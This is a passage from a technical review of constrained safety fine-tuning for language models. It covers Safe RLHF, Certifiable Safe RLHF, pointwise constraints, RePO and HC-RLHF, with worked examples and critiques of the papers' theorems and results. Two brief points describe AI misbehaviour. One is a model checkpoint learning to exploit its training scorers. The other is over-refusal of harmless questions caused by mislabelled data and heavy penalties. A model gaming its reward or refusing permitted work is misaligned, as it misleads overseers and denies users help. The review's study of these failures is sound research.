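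Liu and colleagues prefer the C-DPO model with $\lambda = 0.4$ because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the limit of zero. It is also the only one of them close to the limit, and roughly half of its responses may be unsafe. Beaver-v1 gave up much more reward than the limit required, but probably produced far fewer unsafe responses. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the C-DPO models started from the newer Llama-2-7B.

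The main evidence for the later Beaver models is a set of plots showing the reward and cost of each response to the evaluation prompts. Alpaca-7B's responses are split almost evenly between costs above zero and costs below it, which count as safe. Beaver-v1's responses shift towards lower cost, and fewer of Beaver-v2's have a cost above zero. Beaver-v3's responses move towards higher reward, while most of them keep a cost below zero.

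In the third round, the limit may be binding, with the multiplier holding average cost at the limit while the model earns as much reward as it can. Alternatively, average cost may be below the limit and the multiplier low, so that training mostly rewards helpfulness. The plots don't show which is the case, because they don't mark the average cost, and a model whose average is exactly at the limit can still have most of its responses far below it.

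The plots may also make the models look safer than they are. They show responses from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. Random sampling may give users harmful responses that greedy decoding never produces. The scores come from the unified cost model, so responses whose harm it misses appear on the safe side. Dai and colleagues also used the unified models' scores, together with a small human evaluation, to choose which saved version of each model to keep. This was meant to avoid versions that had learned to exploit the training scorers, but it also favours versions whose harm the unified cost model underestimates, as in the optimizer's curse.

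### Training directly on preferences

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. Du and colleagues reduced this to two models in October 2025. They first use DPO on helpfulness rankings to train a model $\pi_r$. They then train the final model $\pi$ on harmlessness rankings, using the fact that, at the optimum for a given multiplier, the difference in cost between two responses to the same prompt is

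$$c(y_1) - c(y_2) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1)}{\pi(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_2)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]$$

If $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the final model must have reduced the probability of $y_1$ by a larger factor than that of $y_2$, relative to the helpful model. Training adjusts $\pi$ until these reductions match the human rankings, so it doesn't require a separate cost score.

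Rankings still have no zero line, so they can't show whether the model meets its limit. In Du and colleagues' theory, the developer repeatedly collects human safety labels to update the multiplier. In their experiments, one version keeps the multiplier fixed at a value from 1 to 4, and the other adjusts it using the unified cost model from Safe RLHF. The adjustable version starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and needs only 20 more training steps, which take less than an hour.

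Du and colleagues report that the adjustable version performs much better than its starting point, but one of their tables is hard to reconcile with this. In that table, the adjustable version has average scores of $-3.0$ for harmlessness and $-10.0$ for helpfulness at the limit they chose. In another table, the version with a fixed multiplier of 3 scores 10.6 and 0.1 on the same test set. The evidence that adjusting the multiplier helps here is therefore weak.

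Beaver-v3 still did better than Du and colleagues' method on that test set, which comes from the Safe RLHF project. The scores came from Dai and colleagues' own reward and cost models, which could favour a model trained by the same group, but GPT-4 also preferred Beaver-v3. Du and colleagues' method did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its main advantage is that it needs less memory. Unlike Safe RLHF, the fixed-multiplier version can train on a single graphics processor.

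### Applying the multiplier without retraining

In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues moved the multiplier out of training and used it only to choose among several answers from an unchanged model. To set the multiplier, they sample responses to a small set of prompts, estimate the average harm score at each value, and use binary search to find the value that meets the limit.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search gave a weight of 0.6. Raising the weight to 2.0 made the selected responses much less helpful and only slightly more harmless, as scored by the published reward and cost models. At 0.6, the selected responses were more helpful than those from SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method based on DPO, and about as harmless. Versions that steer each word as the model writes, instead of choosing among finished responses, produced less helpful responses than the original model.

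Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods tested, whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini or the published reward and cost models. A developer who uses the newer method can change the limit without retraining, but has to generate and score several responses for every prompt.

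## Certifiable Safe RLHF: a fixed penalty above the limit

An adjustable multiplier needs many updates to reach a suitable value and can overshoot it. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues proposed Certifiable Safe RLHF, a method they have since revised. It keeps most of Safe RLHF's training procedure but replaces the multiplier with a fixed-weight hinge penalty and the cost model with their own classifier.

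They aren't alone in finding multipliers troublesome. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, also list unstable iterative training as a hurdle for constrained fine-tuning. With $J_R$ for average reward and $J_C$ for average measured cost, the new objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\ 0\big)$$

### The theorem and its constant

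Suppose every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. By the theorem, if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises this objective has an average measured cost of at most $d + \varepsilon$. It also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

The proof compares $\pi^*$, the best policy within the limit, with $\hat\pi$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective. The penalty for $\pi^*$ is zero, so its value is its average reward. If $\hat\pi$ exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$, its penalty would be more than $R_{\max}$ and its value would be below zero. Pandit and colleagues conclude that $\pi^*$ would then have the higher value, which contradicts the choice of $\hat\pi$.

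That conclusion requires $\pi^*$ to have a value of at least zero. This is true if rewards are never negative, but the theorem allows negative rewards. In that case, the penalty has to outweigh the whole range of rewards, which requires a weight of $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

A small example shows that the factor of two matters. Let rewards run from −1 to 1, with a limit of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the theorem requires a weight of 10. The model can give a safe answer with reward −1 and cost 0.5, or an unsafe answer with reward 1 and cost 0.69. Always giving the unsafe answer has a value of $1 - 10 \times 0.19 = -0.9$, which is higher than the safe answer's −1. The best policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.19, which is more than $\varepsilon$. At a weight of 20, the unsafe answer's value falls to −2.8, so the safe answer is better.

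The KL penalty that Pandit and colleagues add during training can raise the required weight further. If every safe policy is far from the reference model, $\pi^*$ has a large KL penalty, and the hinge has to outweigh that as well.

In another respect, the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. A hinge penalty leaves no excess over the limit once its weight is above the Lagrange multiplier, which is at most the range of rewards divided by the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the limit is 0.5 and a model can bring its average cost down to 0.1 by refusing, any weight above $2/0.4 = 5$ is enough.

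Pandit and colleagues say that a Lagrangian approach with a fixed weight can't offer such a guarantee. For the safety half of the theorem, this seems to be wrong. If $\hat\pi$ instead maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, it does at least as well on that objective as $\pi^*$, so

$$\lambda\,\big(J_C(\hat\pi) - J_C(\pi^*)\big) \le J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^*) \le 2R_{\max}$$

and the average cost is at most $d + 2R_{\max}/\lambda$, the same bound as for the hinge. The linear penalty loses the other half of the theorem, because it can give up reward that the limit would have allowed. So in theory the hinge is better for helpfulness, and no better for safety.

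### What the certificate covers

The published training settings use a weight of 20 and take the reward from Safe RLHF's reward model, with scores clipped at 50. With $R_{\max} = 50$, the theorem gives $\varepsilon = 50/20 = 2.5$, or 5 with the corrected constant. The new classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so no model could exceed a limit of 0.5 by more than 0.5 anyway, and the guarantee adds no restriction. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 would require a weight of 1,000, or 2,000 with the correction. If the actual rewards never exceeded 10, $\varepsilon$ would still be at least 0.5 with a weight of 20.

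The limit is also loose. The classifier's cut-off for a single response is 0.5, but the limit of 0.5 applies to the average score across responses. If harmful responses score near 1 and safe ones near 0, a model can stay within the limit even when about half of its responses are harmful.

The limit used in training is unclear. The settings list it as −0.4 and −0.5, but an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't be negative. The minus sign is probably a convention. If the code did use a negative limit, the hinge would never be zero, so it would act as a linear penalty of weight 20.

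Training also applies the hinge to the average of each batch, not to the average over all prompts. The settings list four responses per batch on each processor. If one response scores 0.98 and the other three score 0.02, the batch averages 0.26 and the harmful response incurs no penalty. Training can also penalise a model that is within the limit overall. If 20% of its responses are harmful, about 3% of batches contain three or more harmful ones, and these batches are penalised.

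The theorem guarantees less than the word "certifiable" suggests. It describes the exact best policy, which one pass of PPO over the prompts isn't guaranteed to find. If training falls short of the best objective value by $\eta$, the possible excess grows by $\eta/\lambda$, but nobody knows $\eta$ for a real language model. The bound also covers only measured cost, so it leaves out harm that the classifier misses.

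Pandit and colleagues give a second guarantee, for choosing among several finished answers, which, unlike the first, applies to each response. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest $r - \lambda\max(c-d, 0)$. If any candidate is within the limit, a large enough weight keeps the chosen one at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit. A developer could avoid even that excess, and more simply, by discarding every candidate above the limit. In a test with 10 candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when Safe RLHF's model wrote the candidates.

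### The weight in practice

The paper compares two settings for the weight. When the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, scored below 0.5, but many still scored above it. When the weight stayed at 30, every response scored as safe, but many had low rewards, and Pandit and colleagues say that this weight suppressed safe and potentially useful answers.

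The theory doesn't predict the loss at 30, since extra weight above the multiplier doesn't change the best policy. The loss could come from the larger training jumps that a high weight causes, from batches that exceed the limit by chance, or from a penalty that never switched off. The comparison can't separate these causes. It also changes two things at once, since one weight moved and the other was fixed.

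The fixed weight seems to need tuning, although the paper presents the method as free of it. The paper's limitations section says that the right weight depends on the task and that choosing it by hand is a drawback. The developer no longer has to search for a multiplier during one run, but may have to search for a weight over several runs.

### The case against ranking-based cost models

The other half of the proposal is the new classifier, trained only on safety labels. Pandit and colleagues leave out the rankings that Safe RLHF also uses because, they argue, rankings can push a safe response's score above zero.

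An invented example with five responses to one prompt is enough to test the argument. Response A is unsafe, B to E are safe, and people have compared all ten pairs, ranking A the most harmful and E the least. Every score starts at zero. In a gradient step of size 1, each comparison raises the more harmful response's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. Each safety label also moves its response's score by 0.5, up if the response is unsafe and down if it is safe.

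| Response | Label | Change from rankings | Score if each label counts once | Score if labels count in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe | +2.0 | +2.5 | +4.0 |
| B | Safe | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | Safe | 0.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| D | Safe | −1.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| E | Safe | −2.0 | −2.5 | −4.0 |

B is safe, but people ranked it as more harmful than three other responses, and its score rises to +0.5 if its label counts only once. But Safe RLHF's formula includes both labels in every pair, so the last column applies and B stays on the safe side. This also holds after the first step, because if the highest-scoring safe response is above zero, each comparison raises its score by at most 0.5 times the step size, and the label that comes with the comparison lowers it by at least that much.

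So the ranking argument fails for scores that can move independently. But in a neural network, an update for one response changes the scores of all similar ones, so a safe response that shares its vocabulary with harmful ones can end up above zero. Pandit and colleagues also describe this keyword problem.

The classifier is built from Llama-2-7B-chat with a new output layer. Fine-tuning changes only this layer and the model's last six layers. The output is converted to a probability between 0 and 1. The revised paper's dataset has about 3,680 prompts with responses. A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of them, including safe answers with many alarming words. Most of the rest came from other language models and the Safe RLHF data.

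To compare the two scorers fairly, Pandit and colleagues also trained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data, then tested both on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data. Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new classifier flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and 22 of the safe ones.

The old cost model made far more errors than earlier measurements suggest it should. *BeaverTails* (2023), by several of the researchers behind Safe RLHF, gives 95.62% accuracy on safety labels for a similar cost model, and Dai and colleagues reported about the same for their first round. At that accuracy, the model would make about 44 errors on 1,000 examples, not 422. A different version of the model, a different input format or a misplaced cut-off could explain much of the difference. The old model's scores are unbounded, with a cut-off at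 zero, but Pandit and colleagues report them on a scale from 0 to 1.

Peng and colleagues had milder doubts about the old model. They used it as a judge, but warned that it may be inaccurate on unfamiliar data and checked 100 examples with GPT-4.

Even if the new classifier is as good as these figures suggest, they don't show that dropping the rankings is the reason. Llama-2-7B-chat had already been through Meta's safety training, which gave the classifier a head start. Dai and colleagues also got weaker results when they used a classifier's output as the cost, which counts against dropping the rankings as the explanation.

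The new classifier was tested on human-labelled responses to 1,000 prompts, and about 92% of those it passed as safe were safe. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out safe responses that the classifier rejected, and the old cost model scores about the same. The two differ in how many safe responses they pass. In the paper's original version, which used 100 prompts, the new classifier passed 92 of the newly trained language model's responses, and the human expert agreed on 90. The old cost model passed only 29, and the expert agreed on 26.

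The new classifier may be a little lenient. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human reviewers judged 225 of the new language model's replies to the harmless prompts correct, while the new classifier labeled 241 correct and the old cost model 86. The new classifier therefore accepted at least 16 replies that the reviewers did not.

### Separating the penalty from the classifier

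In the revised paper's most useful experiment, the team trained language models with each combination of cost model and penalty. Human evaluators rated the models' responses to prompts from the team's test set and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. WildGuard also rated the JailbreakBench responses. The table gives the share of responses rated safe.

| Cost model | Penalty | Own prompts, human | JailbreakBench, human | JailbreakBench, WildGuard |
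|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 70.3% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Hinge | 93.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Changing only the cost model helped somewhat more than changing only the penalty, and changing both helped more than the two separate gains added together. Scores from WildGuard, which was not used in training, put the rows in the same order, so it is unlikely that the evaluators simply favoured their own method. With the old cost model, the hinge improved the human ratings of JailbreakBench by 10.5 points. This gain is about twice its standard error, but it is only suggestive because each row may come from a single training run. The two cost models also use different scales, so the same weight or limit would not be equivalent across rows.

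In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new model's response to Safe RLHF's about 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. Pandit and colleagues built and labelled the test set themselves, in the same effort that produced their classifier's training data, and it concentrates on the cases the classifier was meant to handle. The new model's advantage was smaller on outside prompts but still large. On 120 of the team's own jailbreak prompts, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe responses and the new model gave 14, compared with 86 and 17 out of 200 on JailbreakBench.

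SACPO, a method that applies DPO in separate steps and uses neither the hinge nor the new classifier, was tested on the same 1,172 prompts. The new classifier rated 922 of SACPO's responses safe, compared with 919 from the model trained against that classifier, although the trained model gave more helpful responses (987 to 930). The trained model's own classifier therefore rated 253 of its responses, or 22%, unsafe. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, the model's average measured cost is about 0.2, which is well inside a limit of 0.5 despite those unsafe responses.

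## Pointwise constraints: what an average limit leaves in the tail

Safe RLHF and the fixed-hinge method both limit average harm, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. In July 2026, Hounie and colleagues tested pointwise constraints, which require each training example to meet the limit. They compared this approach with a fixed penalty and an average constraint on three tasks, focusing mostly on the examples where each method did worst.

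### One multiplier per example

The safety experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions and never refused. Training kept its answers to ordinary instructions close to the original ones, subject to two limits. The probability of a standard refusal had to be high enough on every unsafe prompt and low enough on every ordinary prompt.

The limits apply to the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), so training doesn't use a harm score. One setting for unsafe prompts was −0.24, which requires a typical probability of about 79% per token. A violation here means the model is too unlikely to refuse.

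Let $v_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ exceeds its limit. Each example has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. In the simplest version, $\lambda_i$ follows the usual update rule, with $v_i$ in place of the average excess. The multiplier stays near zero for an example the model handles easily and rises each time training returns to an example the model keeps failing on.

In neural networks, even the best multipliers may not lead to the best model. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier with a quadratic penalty. The slope of their formula gives example $i$ the weight

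$$w_i = \max(0,\ \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the quadratic part. With $\alpha = 1$, an example with a multiplier of 0.4 and an excess of 0.3 has a weight of 1.0. The weight falls to 0.4 when the example reaches its limit, and to zero when it is 0.2 inside. The extra term responds immediately to the current excess, like the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added for robots.

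Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of examples and measure how far each is above or below its limit.
2. Raise the multipliers of examples above the limit and lower the others in the batch.
3. Update the model once, using the weight $w_i$ for each example.

The method stores only one extra number per example, and it added no noticeable training time.

### Relaxing limits that are too costly

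Some examples' limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because two nearly identical prompts have opposite labels. Under the simple rule, the multipliers for these examples would grow forever and could eventually dominate training. Hounie and colleagues let each example exceed its limit by an allowance $u_i$, with a penalty of $\beta u_i^2$.

The best allowance balances this price against the benefit of a looser limit. The multiplier measures the benefit per unit of allowance, and the price rises at a rate of $2\beta u_i$, so

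$$u_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 10$, an example with a multiplier of 4 gets an allowance of 0.2. If the model can't get an example any closer than 0.5 above its limit, its multiplier stops growing at 10. A higher $\beta$ makes the limits stricter.

A limit on the probability of violations, like the one for robots, would also allow some failures, but it does not distinguish slight violations from severe ones. The quadratic penalty is higher for one large violation than for several small ones with the same total.

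### The worst 5% of cases

To compare the worst failures, Hounie and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the mean loss in the worst 5% of cases. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, gives the general definition for a loss $Z$ and a share $\epsilon$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon[Z] = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \ge F_Z^{-1}(1-\epsilon)\big]$$

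The value $F_Z^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$ separates the worst cases from the rest. Suppose 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other five have costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is −0.75, which meets a limit of zero, but the CVaR is 4.

On the safety task, CVaR in log probability per token was 0.32 for the fixed penalty, 0.31 for the average constraint and 0.09 for pointwise constraints. If the limits were the same, the gap of 0.22 between the last two would make a ten-token refusal in the worst cases about nine times as likely under pointwise constraints as under the average constraint.

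Hounie and colleagues also scored the models' responses with the unified cost model from Safe RLHF. The last column of the table shows how far each model moved from its starting point on ordinary instructions.

| Method | Responses scored harmless | KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, weight 5 | 71% ± 9 | 1.9 |
| Average constraint, looser limit | 53% ± 10 | 0.37 |
| Average constraint, stricter limit | 78% ± 30 | 5 |
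| Pointwise constraints | 96% ± 2 | 0.2 |

The average constraint's CVaR of 0.31 probably comes from the looser limit, because the KL distance reported with it is almost the same. If so, the CVaR comparison is somewhat unfair to average constraints.

In a larger set of results, models that refused almost every unsafe prompt did worse on ordinary instructions. A GPT-5.1 judge compared each model's answers to these instructions with the starting model's, so the baseline win rate is 50%. The pointwise model refused 99.8% of unsafe prompts and had a win rate of 45.0%. The model trained with the stricter average limit refused all of them and had a win rate of 41.2%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and some of the difference between the two models could be chance.

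The cost model scored 96.4% of responses harmless under the stricter average limit and 96.6% under pointwise constraints. But the table gives a mean of only 78% for the same average limit, with a very large spread. An average constraint can apparently match pointwise constraints on safety in a good run, but it is much less reliable.

### Why heavier penalties leave the tail

Hounie and colleagues used a search task to test whether a developer could get rid of the worst violations by raising the penalty weight or tightening the average limit. For each query, a model scored ten passages, only one of which was relevant. Training favoured short passages, but the relevant one had to outscore each of the others by a set margin.

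In the table, a positive excess is a violation. The length loss is the objective that training tries to minimise.

| Method | Mean excess | CVaR of excess | Length loss | Relevant passage in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit, margin 50 | −59 | 112 | 1.7 | 62% |
| Average limit, margin 100 | −155 | 145 | 40.3 | 81% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | −74 | 224 | 2.4 | 55% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | −162 | 112 | 43.6 | 78% |
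| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | −185 | 21 | 81.5 | 81% |
| Pointwise, margin 3 | −3.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 90% |

Doubling the required average margin changed the mean a lot but made the worst violations slightly larger. Hounie and colleagues conclude that heavier fixed penalties don't reduce large violations either, although their figures only partly support this. The heaviest penalty cut CVaR from 224 to 21, which is still 14 times the pointwise figure, and the length loss was about 60 times higher.

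The raw violations probably exaggerate the difference between methods, because the scores have no fixed scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make every margin and violation ten times larger without changing the ranking. The last column doesn't have this problem, and pointwise constraints lead there by about 9 percentage points.

An invented example shows why violations persist in the tail. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, 10% are hard, and the model starts 1 unit over the limit on both. Reducing the excess by $e$ lowers helpfulness by $e^2/2$ units on an easy prompt and $5e^2$ on a hard one. Training reduces each excess until any further reduction would lower helpfulness more than it lowers the penalty. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the excess falls by $\lambda$ on easy prompts and only $\lambda/10$ on hard ones.

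| Rule | Weight, easy | Weight, hard | Excess, easy | Excess, hard | Average helpfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit of 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Average limit of −1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −1.20 | 0.78 | 2.20 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 10 | 10 | −9.00 | 0.00 | 45.5 |
| Pointwise limit of 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Tightening the average limit by a full unit makes the easy prompts much safer than necessary and barely changes the hard ones. A weight of 10 fixes the hard prompts but ruins the answers to the easy ones. Pointwise multipliers put the high weight only on the prompts that need it.

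The pointwise limit reduces helpfulness more here than an average limit of the same size. The best model under a pointwise limit can never be more helpful than the best model under the same limit on average, because any model that meets a limit on every example also meets it on average. On the safety task, however, the pointwise model stayed closer to the starting model than either average-constrained model did, so training with the average constraint probably didn't reach its best solution.

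The third task shows how an average can hide weak results in ordinary use. A model with 1 billion parameters had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask the user a follow-up question or say that it couldn't help. With an average constraint, its F1 score was 87% for requests it should have declined and 60% for those that needed a follow-up question. With pointwise constraints, the first score was 8 points lower, at 79%, and the second was 17 points higher, at 77%.

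### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues, who described safety compensation in 2024, proposed a simpler remedy called Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). It penalises only the unsafe responses:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\, 0)\big]$$

Certifiable Safe RLHF averages the costs of responses and then applies the hinge, whereas RePO applies the hinge to each response before averaging. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, and the limit is zero. The average cost is −2.5, so a hinge on the average gives no penalty. RePO counts the costs as 0 and 5 and penalises their average of 2.5.

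RePO uses the cost model to sort each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone, so the model gains nothing by making them even safer. For unsafe responses, it uses the Safe RLHF combination of reward and cost. All prompts share one penalty weight, which never falls and rises whenever a batch contains unsafe responses, up to a preset maximum.

Peng and colleagues prove that, without this maximum, the method is equivalent to forbidding every unsafe response. A standard language model can't fully satisfy that rule, because it gives every possible response a nonzero probability. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that satisfies the rule may be impossible, and they aim for safety on nearly all prompts.

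The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The cost model is the one both methods used in training. GPT-4o judged responses to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
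| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

For Alpaca-7B, the two trained models had similar average costs, but about 4% of the RePO model's responses were unsafe, compared with 9% of the other's, and its average reward was higher. GPT-4o still judged 28% of the RePO model's responses unsafe, so a high pass rate on the training scorer is weak evidence of safety on harder prompts. The comparison uses a published Safe RLHF model, Beaver-v1, which may differ from the RePO model in more than the penalty.

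RePO calls into question whether individual multipliers are necessary. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a shared penalty of weight 10 that applies only above the limit would reduce the excess to zero on both kinds of prompt and push no further, matching the pointwise solution and its helpfulness loss of 0.95. The fixed penalty that Hounie and colleagues tested seems to have been linear, since it kept pushing examples already far inside the limit. A heavy penalty that applied only above the limit would have been a harder baseline to beat.

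### Limits on the shape of the distribution

A developer can also constrain the tail without setting a limit for every example. If the average cost of the worst 5% of responses (the CVaR) is at or below zero, at most 5% of responses can have a cost above zero. Low costs within that 5% can still offset high ones, but safe responses outside it can't.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the trained model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's. The trained model should exceed any given cost threshold no more often than the reference does. The paper reports fewer safety violations than Safe RLHF at competitive helpfulness. The protection is only relative, though, so if the reference model produces high-cost responses too often, the trained model may too.

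*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes the desired CVaR level as an input, so a developer can make the model more cautious after training. This model closely matched models trained separately for each level. The evaluation relied mainly on reward and cost models, which the paper calls imperfect proxies for human judgement. The paper gives no rule for choosing the level.

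### Small models and trusted labels

The pointwise results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. The safety data covered only three harms: violence, financial or property crime, and privacy violations. Hounie and colleagues kept only examples that more than two crowdworkers had labelled, all in agreement. Real safety data contains many disputed cases, where a strict limit is most likely to cause trouble.

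Pointwise training treats each label as true. If someone labels a harmless question about kitchen knives as unsafe, the multiplier for that question rises until the model refuses to answer it. An average constraint is less sensitive to such errors, because one wrong label among thousands hardly affects the shared multiplier.

The relaxation limits the damage, but it can't separate wrong labels from hard examples, since both have large multipliers. It may therefore loosen the limit most for dangerous prompts on which refusal is hard to learn. In the safety task, relaxing the limits with $\beta = 20$ raised the win rate from 45.0% to 46.8% but lowered the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 99.8% to 73.0%.

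New prompts have no multipliers, so the model has to generalise from the training examples. But when Hounie and colleagues first used data from the Safe RLHF project, pointwise constraints changed the results on training examples and hardly changed them on test examples. They then switched to the larger dataset behind the results above. They deserve credit for reporting the failure, but the safety figures therefore describe a dataset on which the method was already known to work better.

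The refusal rate is also a narrow measure, because it only counts responses that begin with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Training directly raised the probability of standard refusals. The cost model's 96% is better evidence, though the cost model has known errors. The helpfulness tests used ordinary instructions, so they could easily miss an increase in refusals of harmless questions that sound alarming.

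## High-confidence safe RLHF: a safety margin and a held-out test

A model can meet an average or pointwise limit on its training prompts and still exceed it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a release test to Safe RLHF. The developer sets some prompts aside, trains on the rest under a stricter limit, and releases the model only if its responses to the unseen prompts pass a statistical test.

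### The Seldonian framework

The test comes from a framework that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* and published in Science in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. An ordinary constraint applies to a trained model, but a Seldonian constraint applies to the whole procedure that produces it:

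$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $a(D)$ is the model that procedure $a$ produces from data $D$, and $g$ measures unwanted behaviour and is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the average measured cost minus the limit $d$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a developer who repeated the procedure many times on fresh data would get an unacceptable model at most one time in ten.

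Thomas and colleagues argue that a penalty in the objective can't give this assurance, because an algorithm with limited data may return a harmful solution. In their tests on simulated diabetes patients, a conventional algorithm for adjusting insulin doses often returned dosing rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Their Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It could keep the existing rule when the data were insufficient, and it began to find safe improvements with three to six months of data.

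The user still has to choose $g$. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address harms the user never considered.

### Training under a stricter limit

During training, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with

$$\hat\mu + K\hat\sigma \le d$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of measured cost over recent responses. The multiple $K$ depends on the number of responses in a training batch, $B$, and the number of test prompts, $n$:

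$$K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, both $t_B$ and $t_n$ are about 1.3. They come from Student's t distribution, which statisticians use to estimate a mean from a sample. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. These factors widen the margin to compensate for measured costs that are too low because training compares many versions of the model on the same data.

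The published settings use four processors with 32 responses each, and 4,000 test prompts. If this means $B$ is 128, then $K$ is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 8 and a limit of zero, training has to bring the average cost down to −4.

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the stricter limit. Because the limit includes the standard deviation, the penalty for raising one response's cost $c$ by a small amount depends on how high the cost already is. Per unit of cost, it is

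$$\lambda\left(1 + K\,\frac{c - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

With the numbers above, this is $2.5\lambda$ for a response with a cost of 20 and zero for one at −20. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful responses and gains nothing by making the safest ones safer. This reduces the safety compensation that a plain average allows.

### The release test

After training, the model answers the $n$ unseen prompts and the cost model scores its responses. From their average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the developer computes an upper confidence bound:

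$$U = \bar c + t_n\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $U$ is at or below $d$, the developer releases the model. Otherwise the procedure returns "no solution found".

Suppose there are 400 unseen prompts, the standard deviation is 8 and the limit is zero. The standard error is $8/\sqrt{400} = 0.4$, so the bound is 0.51 above the average.

| Model | Average cost on unseen prompts | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
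| A | −4.0 | −3.5 | Released |
| B | −0.9 | −0.4 | Released |
| C | −0.3 | +0.2 | No solution found |

Model C's average is below the limit, but 400 prompts are too few to rule out a true average above it. With 4,000 prompts the margin would shrink to 0.16, and the same average would pass.

The procedure can release an unsafe model only if the true average is above $d$ while the bound $U$ is at or below $d$. In that case $U$ is below the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This argument holds however the developer trained the model. The stricter training limit only makes the model more likely to pass the test.

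Model A is exactly at the training limit from the earlier example and is still ten standard errors below zero. With these settings, the test would hardly ever reject a model that met its training limit on similar prompts. It would mostly reject models that never met that limit or that behave worse on new prompts.

### Why the prompts must be unseen

The proof holds only if the test prompts were not used in any way to produce the model. Training lowers costs most on the training prompts, for example by teaching the model to refuse those requests. A model could average a cost of −6 on its training prompts and +1 on new ones, so it would pass a test on the training prompts but exceed the limit in use.

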